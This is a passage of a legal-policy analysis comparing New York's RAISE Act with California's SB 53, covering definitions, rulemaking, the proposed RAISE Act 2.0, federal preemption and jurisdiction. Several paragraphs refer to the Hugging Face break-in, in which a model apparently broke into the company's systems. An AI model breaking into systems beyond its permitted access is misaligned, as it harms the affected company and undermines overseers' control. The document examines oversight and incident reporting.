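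New York also lacks California's yearly review of which models and companies the law covers. The review matters because the compute threshold can go out of date. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computing, those models would fall below 10^26 operations and outside both laws. A California official would have a duty to notice this. New York's office may recommend any changes in the annual reports it must produce from 1 January 2028, but it has no duty to examine coverage.

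### Can the shared definition drift apart?

New York copied California's wording into its own statute instead of referring to SB 53, so an amendment in one state does not change the law in the other. If California lowered its casualty threshold to 25, New York's would stay at more than 50 until New York's legislature amended it.

New York's office can also make rules to implement the act, within limits. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), New York's highest court struck down a state council's restrictions on indoor smoking because the council had decided policy questions that belonged to the legislature. A rule that changed "fifty" to "thirty" would fail because it would contradict the statute. A rule explaining a vague term has a better chance, though the outcome may depend on the term. In *Kurcsics v. Merchants Mutual Insurance* (1980), the same court explained that judges defer to an agency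 on questions that call for its specialized knowledge, but have little reason to defer when the only question is what the legislature's words mean.

Courts might defer to an agency with technical staff on the meaning of "expert-level assistance," but "a single incident" is closer to ordinary language. If the office declared that all thefts by one agent within a month were a single incident, a developer could object, with a good chance of winning, that the rule restored the "course of conduct" wording that California's legislators had deleted before New York copied the text.

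The office has more freedom over reporting, because the requirements it adds could cover events outside the definition. The two states could then receive quite different information even if their definitions stayed the same.

New York's office can approve a federal reporting standard, Morrison Foerster explains, and developers can then follow it instead of the state's own incident-reporting rules. California's SB 53 has a similar clause. The federal standard must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, so a federal rule with a ten-day deadline would probably qualify in California, where the limit is fifteen days, but probably not in New York.

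The laws could diverge most directly through new legislation. At the end of October 2026, Senator Gounardes and Assemblymember Jordan Wright introduced a bill called the RAISE Act 2.0. StateScoop's *New York's RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that it would cover companies that had spent more than $1 billion over three years developing frontier models. The bill would bring back the kind of spending test that lawmakers had just dropped, to cover well-funded companies with no public product. A startup with no revenue that had spent $1.2 billion on frontier models has only the lighter duties now but would have the heavier ones under the bill.

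Companies would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research is automated, and tell the state within 72 hours of a significant increase in risk. State-licensed examiners would check their safety work. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reports that companies would also have to assess risks every 90 days, and that fines could reach $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day after that.

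The bill would also let DIGIT limit the computing a developer uses for training or automated research when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks, and let the attorney general ask a court to halt dangerous activities. If the bill keeps the act's existing definition, which New York borrowed from California for a disclosure law, that definition would help determine when the state could slow a company's research. Developers would then have far more reason to fight in court over what "foreseeable and material" means. California's legislators wrote the definition for a law with no such power and might well have chosen narrower words if it had included one.

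Ben Snyder of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told StateScoop that regulators now depend largely on what companies volunteer and on employees who speak up at some risk to their careers. Snyder added that outside researchers had only a few days and limited information to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. This is a good argument for the examiners but a weaker one for limits on computing, which would need a regulator able to judge how much danger a given amount of research creates.

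The bill was in the Senate Rules Committee in early November. The legislature's two-year term ends with 2026, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January unless lawmakers pass it first. Hochul's position may matter more. She had the June bill's ban on dangerous releases removed, but Spangler reported that in September she said the state could also require safeguards such as a "kill switch". That would be close to the shutdown requirement in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Her office's November announcement, quoted by Bot Mutiny, said only that she would "continue exploring ways to build on the RAISE Act".

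### Federal preemption

Congress could override both states' laws, a power known as preemption. The president cannot do this by executive order alone, so Trump's December 2025 order depends on the courts or new legislation.

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft would bar states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

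The draft would probably suspend the RAISE Act's rules on frameworks, since a framework governs how a company develops its models. New York could argue that a duty to report an injury caused by a model already on sale concerns use rather than development. During the three-year suspension, the federal definition of "catastrophic" would matter more to developers than the one the two states share.

A House bill introduced in July would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). By mid-September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills across both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). The senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee then published her own framework for catastrophic AI risks, as Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans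 To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported. None of these proposals had become law by 4 November. According to 張, the country still had no federal statute with general rules for private AI systems at that point. New York's act will therefore very probably take effect with no federal law preempting it.

### Is a second law redundant?

New York's law overlaps so much with California's that it can look unnecessary. Large developers already publish frameworks under SB 53, and California can already fine a company that breaks its framework. New York adds another filing, another fee and another set of officials, who may interpret "expert-level" differently from California's. These burdens are small for the largest companies, but they come with no new limit on what a developer may release.

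Supporters of New York's law can reply that a law's effect depends on who applies it. California's Office of Emergency Services decided that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the reporting threshold, but the wording also allowed the opposite answer, and a second agency applying the same text could have disagreed. This is the best reason for having a second law. It is stronger than the argument for faster reporting, because an early report helps only if the office has people who can act on it.

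A regulator with experience in finance may also have useful connections to regulators in other states. Narayan, a contributor to the legal publication Lawfare, proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (2026) that New York send confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already use. States without an AI law could then learn about dangers to their residents. New York can exempt the reports from its own public-records law but not from those of other states, so the plan would need confidentiality agreements.

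Secrecy also limits what a second regulator can do for the public. Incident reports are confidential in New York, as they are in California, and the office's annual report will contain only anonymized totals. If six companies register and one has an incident, even a short description might identify it, so the office may decide to write very little. The office must send the annual report to the governor and legislative leaders, but the law does not explicitly require it to make the report public.

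New York's law also has a narrower geographic scope than California's. The RAISE Act requires a link to the state, and Morrison Foerster notes that SB 53 has no express equivalent. New York's law would therefore seem not to cover a model that a San Francisco company trained and used only in its own California offices. Narayan points out that companies often run their most advanced models internally, sometimes with fewer safeguards. The Hugging Face case shows how hard it could be to decide whether a model operates in New York. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City, so the state could argue that a model that broke into its systems was operating partly in New York. OpenAI could answer that a model operates where the computers running it are.

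OpenAI and Anthropic both told The New York Times that having similar laws in two large states was good for policy, according to 張. This suggests that the second law adds little to their burden, possibly because it requires little more than California's already does.
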